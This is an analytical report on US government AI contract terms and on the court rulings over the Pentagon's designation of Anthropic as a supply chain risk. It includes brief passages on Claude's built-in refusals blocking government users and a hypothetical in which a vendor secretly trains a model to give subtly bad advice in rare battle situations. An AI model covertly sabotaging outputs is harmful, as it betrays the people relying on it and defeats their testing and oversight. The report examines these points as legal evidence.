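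The clause would still override a vendor's conflicting terms, including those in its usage policy. If an order covers only summarising benefit claims, the licence gives the agency no right to use the model for surveillance, so the vendor's ban on surveillance does not conflict with it. If the order calls for surveillance, the licence covers it, and the clause would probably override the vendor's ban. A vendor would have to object before signing, and would have less room to negotiate afterwards because the June draft removed the parties' right to revise an order's terms by agreement. Pullin and colleagues note that changes would need the contracting officer's written authorisation.

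The June draft made one part of the clause stricter. It requires contractors to ensure that their models are truthful and politically neutral, while the March draft asked them to make "commercial efforts" to do so. A contractor that fails to fix a violation after written notice can lose the contract and owe the costs of removing the system, up to a cap. Even without a ban on refusals, an official who regarded a model's refusal as an ideological judgment could use this provision to challenge it. Pullin and colleagues therefore advise contractors to check how their models handle politically sensitive questions.

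The June draft also replaced the single category of service provider with four roles, from the developer that trains the model to the company that delivers the finished product. Each role has its own duties, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The small firm with the document tool would no longer be responsible for its developer's compliance with the whole clause. But it would still need the developer to accept or attest to some duties, and it would have no more leverage over the developer than before.

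Industry groups focused on this problem in their comments. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell through GSA, asked in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) for them to be protected from liability when a model provider refuses to change its standard terms or disclose information. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to model developers, and asked GSA to delete the word "irrevocable". PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable. Anyone can download such a model, so its developer may not know that a federal contractor is using it.

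The clause appears to have still been a draft in early December 2026. In its June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA asked for comments by August 3, before deciding on any further action. That action could be a formal rulemaking or a "deviation", a quicker way for an agency to depart from the standard procurement rules.

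### Purchased location data under each set of terms

A hypothetical case shows how much the wording matters. Suppose a military office legally buys a year of phone location records for everyone who lives near a naval base. It wants a model to pick out the phones that often pass the perimeter fence, trace each one to its owner's home and work out whom the owner meets.

Under a plain any-lawful-use term, the office can run the analysis without the vendor's approval, as long as the analysis is legal. GSA's March draft would have let a civilian agency do the same and barred the vendor's filters from blocking the work. Under the June draft, the agency could do this only if the work fell within the scope of its contract.

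Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon forbid mass surveillance of Americans, and tracking everyone around a base seems to be a clear example. The office would need an exception or another company's model. Anthropic's general policy is stricter, so a police agency bound by it could not track even one person's phone without consent.

OpenAI's answer changed within days. Under the February wording, the office could have argued, probably successfully, that its monitoring was not "unconstrained" because it had a foreign intelligence purpose and followed the department's rules. The March amendment bars deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data, and following each phone home is deliberate on any ordinary reading. If the office belonged to the NSA, it could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

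The answers differ again if the office wants only to find one foreign spy. It knows the spy's travel pattern and asks the model to search the same records for a phone that matches it. An any-lawful-use term permits this if the law does. OpenAI's amended wording probably permits it too, because the office does not intend to surveil the Americans whose records the model processes. It is unclear whether Anthropic's terms permit it.

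The office might then keep the results and start following the Americans who nearly matched. That would break OpenAI's terms and probably Anthropic's too. OpenAI might notice the change in the queries if its monitoring works as described, but Anthropic would have no way to see it.

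## The court rulings on punishing a company for its terms

Hegseth's determination of March 3, 2026 invoked two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On March 9 it sued in federal district court in Northern California to challenge the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252) and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted on February 27. It challenged the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713) in the D.C. Circuit, the only court that Congress allows to review exclusions under that law. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in the California case. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon, two to one, on September 25.

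### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Section 3252 dates from 2010, when Congress feared that the globalisation of the IT industry had left military networks open to attack. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and heads of other agencies can use it too. Their definitions are similar, but small differences in wording decided much of the litigation.

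| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do to a system or product | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Effect on how it works | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
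| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology products more broadly |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | The agency must give notice and a chance to respond first, unless the need is urgent |

Under either law, the secretary must determine in writing that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. An exclusion can apply to subcontractors, so it can stop Palantir from including Claude in a product it sells to the Pentagon, but it does not apply to Palantir's private business. The government conceded in California that no statute supported Hegseth's order that military contractors end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

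Both courts issued interim orders. On March 26, Lin suspended the February 27 orders and the Section 3252 designation. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military procurement during a war, MeriTalk reported. Contractors therefore still could not use Claude on Pentagon contracts, but civilian agencies could buy it.

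### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic mainly claimed that the government had punished it for protected speech. The US District Court for the Northern District of California asked whether the company's public statements were a substantial motive for the sanctions, and then whether the government had shown that it would have imposed the sanctions even without those statements. The government's lawyers argued that bargaining over a contract is not protected speech, and that a company that refused the clause without commenting publicly would have seemed just as risky.

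Lin relied heavily on what officials had written at the time. Michael complained in his risk memo that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW", and he listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. The military had used Claude under the same two limits for two years, and Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record before the dispute became public.

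One step in her reasoning is weaker. The government had told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract, and she took this as a concession that the company would have been designated even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. That is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, which threatened a designation only if Anthropic refused.

Courts give the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it governs. Lin held that this leniency did not apply, because the government had barred Anthropic from every agency and told private companies to stop dealing with it. She added that Anthropic would win even under the lenient test. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer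 yes or no.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The designation damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, so officials owed it notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless they could show real urgency. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. An earlier hearing might have mattered, because Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, and the company had evidence that it could not.

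Lin read "adversary" and the verbs around it in the statute as describing covert acts, not an open disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable but never discussed any, and his letters to Congress omitted the explanation that the law requires. Department rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over AI assessments in a reorganisation, but the Pentagon did not show that it had changed the rule. His memo came one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, which Lin took as a sign that the Pentagon wrote its reasons to fit the result.

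Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and on one procedural claim she ruled for five agencies, including NASA, that had taken only interim steps. She also did not give Anthropic any right to sell on its own terms. The Pentagon remained "free to select the AI vendor of its choice" and could lawfully end its contracts with the company. Her ruling protected Anthropic from the wider sanctions, which the company estimated would cost it half or more of its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026.

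Thayer, whose institute backed the government, agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security. But he argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses, and the court in Washington accepted that argument.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which held that Section 4713 requires no bad motive. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from the technology trade association CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, Anthropic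 manipulates Claude when it trains the model to avoid certain tasks, and it denies the Pentagon a function when Claude declines to perform it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252, so the two rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean.

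The rulings are harder to reconcile on the facts. The D.C. Circuit wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform. But the refusals at the CDC came from the commercial model, and Michael's own memo treated the operation as permitted. The majority's account is still defensible if the test is whether the secretary could reasonably worry, because a commander does not have to wait for a failure, but this is weak evidence for a finding of "ample support".

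On free speech, the majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the reasoning, which relies on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract in July 2025. Talks continued after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026. Hegseth acted only after Anthropic's final refusal of the clause. Although his post contained insults, the judges read it as a complaint about that refusal.

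Two hypothetical companies illustrate the courts' disagreement. One accepts the clause but keeps criticising the Pentagon in public, while the other refuses the clause and tells nobody. Hegseth's ultimatum suggests that the critic would not have been blacklisted, which supports the D.C. Circuit. It is less clear whether the Pentagon would have blacklisted the quiet company or simply bought from a competitor. Michael's complaints about the press make the latter quite plausible, which supports Lin.

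The scope of the cases also explains some of the difference. Lin was judging a government-wide ban and a boycott along with the designation, and the company's refusal of a Pentagon clause does little to explain measures that broad. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Pentagon's decision about its own supply chain, which the refusal explains much more naturally.

Anthropic also objected that the Pentagon had claimed urgency to avoid giving notice first. The Pentagon sent a supplemental notice with its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. The majority held that any error was harmless because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge" and so could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. This reasoning is not very convincing, because Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was final. An official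 who has publicly committed to a decision is less likely to change his mind than one who has yet to decide, and Congress presumably required advance notice for that reason.

### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She dissented only on the ground that Section 4713 did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free speech claim.

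She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words beside it. Sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions are secret acts by an enemy, so the phrase should cover other acts of that kind. In the passages that CCIA quotes, she described the law's targets as "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her reading, the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

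The statute's wording gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "adversary" in 2010, and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts. Someone can also extract data without intending sabotage. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements point to other threats.

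Henderson's reading seems better, mainly because the majority's is so broad. Every software maker skilfully designs its product to control what the product does. On the majority's reading, Microsoft would be manipulating Windows whenever it left out a feature that the Pentagon wanted. The secretary would still have to find that excluding Microsoft was necessary for national security, so the majority did not make every supplier a designated risk. But its definition excludes little, and the remaining limits depend largely on the secretary's judgment, to which the majority deferred.

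### Control over new versions of Claude

Much of the factual dispute was about what Anthropic could do to a model the military already uses. In a declaration dated March 17, Michael said it was reasonably likely that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that it cannot access a deployed model. Michael's next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from model updates, and the government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

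The D.C. Circuit also considered future versions of the installed model. Anthropic shapes how each new version behaves through training, and the majority wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a fair point, because Hegseth wanted the latest models in service quickly, which gives a supplier that controls the next version real influence over a military that depends on it.

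Lin considered the same argument and found no emergency. The Pentagon decides when to install a new model, and the government offered no evidence that its tests would miss a vulnerability that Anthropic had introduced.

How much the tests would catch depends on what Anthropic did. If it trained the next Claude to refuse all help with choosing targets, testers would soon notice when they asked for it, and the Pentagon could keep the old version while it looked for another supplier. That would be disruptive, but any company can cause similar disruption by discontinuing a product. If Anthropic secretly trained the model to give subtly bad advice in one rare kind of battle, testers could easily miss it. However, neither court identified evidence that Anthropic had ever tried anything like that.

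At the May hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. Both remarks are equally true of other companies' models, as the government had conceded in California, so the only remaining justification for the designation was the government's distrust of Anthropic. It may be sensible to distrust a supplier that has announced which lawful uses it will not support. Distrust is a good reason to buy from someone else, which the Pentagon could do without a designation.

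The designation's practical advantage is that it reaches contractors who build Claude into their own products. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every contractor's use of the model. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors. Her example was a rule against subcontracting with firms the government has barred, but that rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which may include some versions of Claude. The Pentagon therefore had a problem, but it could have tried to solve it by writing a ban on Claude into its contracts for military systems, without declaring the company a danger to national security.

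### The removal order, Mythos and the appeals

Within days of the designation, the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered the removal of Claude. Lin dates the order to March 5, while the D.C. Circuit dates it to March 6. The order gave the department's offices 180 days to take Anthropic's products off all their systems and required them to write the ban into current and future contracts. The deadline fell in early September, but Lin's injunction complicated the removal. That summer, government lawyers pointed out to her that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. According to WIRED, which Bot Mutiny cites, the September ruling keeps the Section 4713 label in place indefinitely.

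Meanwhile, other parts of the government were working with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. In April the company announced Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in important software. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing Mythos to outsiders, and that Amodei discussed possible collaboration with the White House on April 17. Lin also cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy the model and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies.

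The NSA's reported use of Mythos is especially awkward for the government because the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Officials who believed that Anthropic might poison its models would have little reason to let one near the country's most sensitive networks. The government could answer that defensive security work is different from combat, and that no other supplier offered the capability it wanted. But that would mean the risk could be managed use by use, and Hegseth had determined that no less intrusive measure was available. Lin wrote that the government submitted no evidence to explain the inconsistency.

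On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit panel or the full court to rehear its case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. It also argued that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's decision. In late November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent gives the other judges a narrow way to rule for Anthropic without deciding why Hegseth acted.

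The petition appears to have still been pending then. In California, the government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August decision has since superseded the injunction, so the government needs a separate appeal to overturn that decision. If the Ninth Circuit upheld her findings on retaliation while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stood, two appeals courts would disagree about why the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and the Supreme Court would have more reason to hear the dispute.
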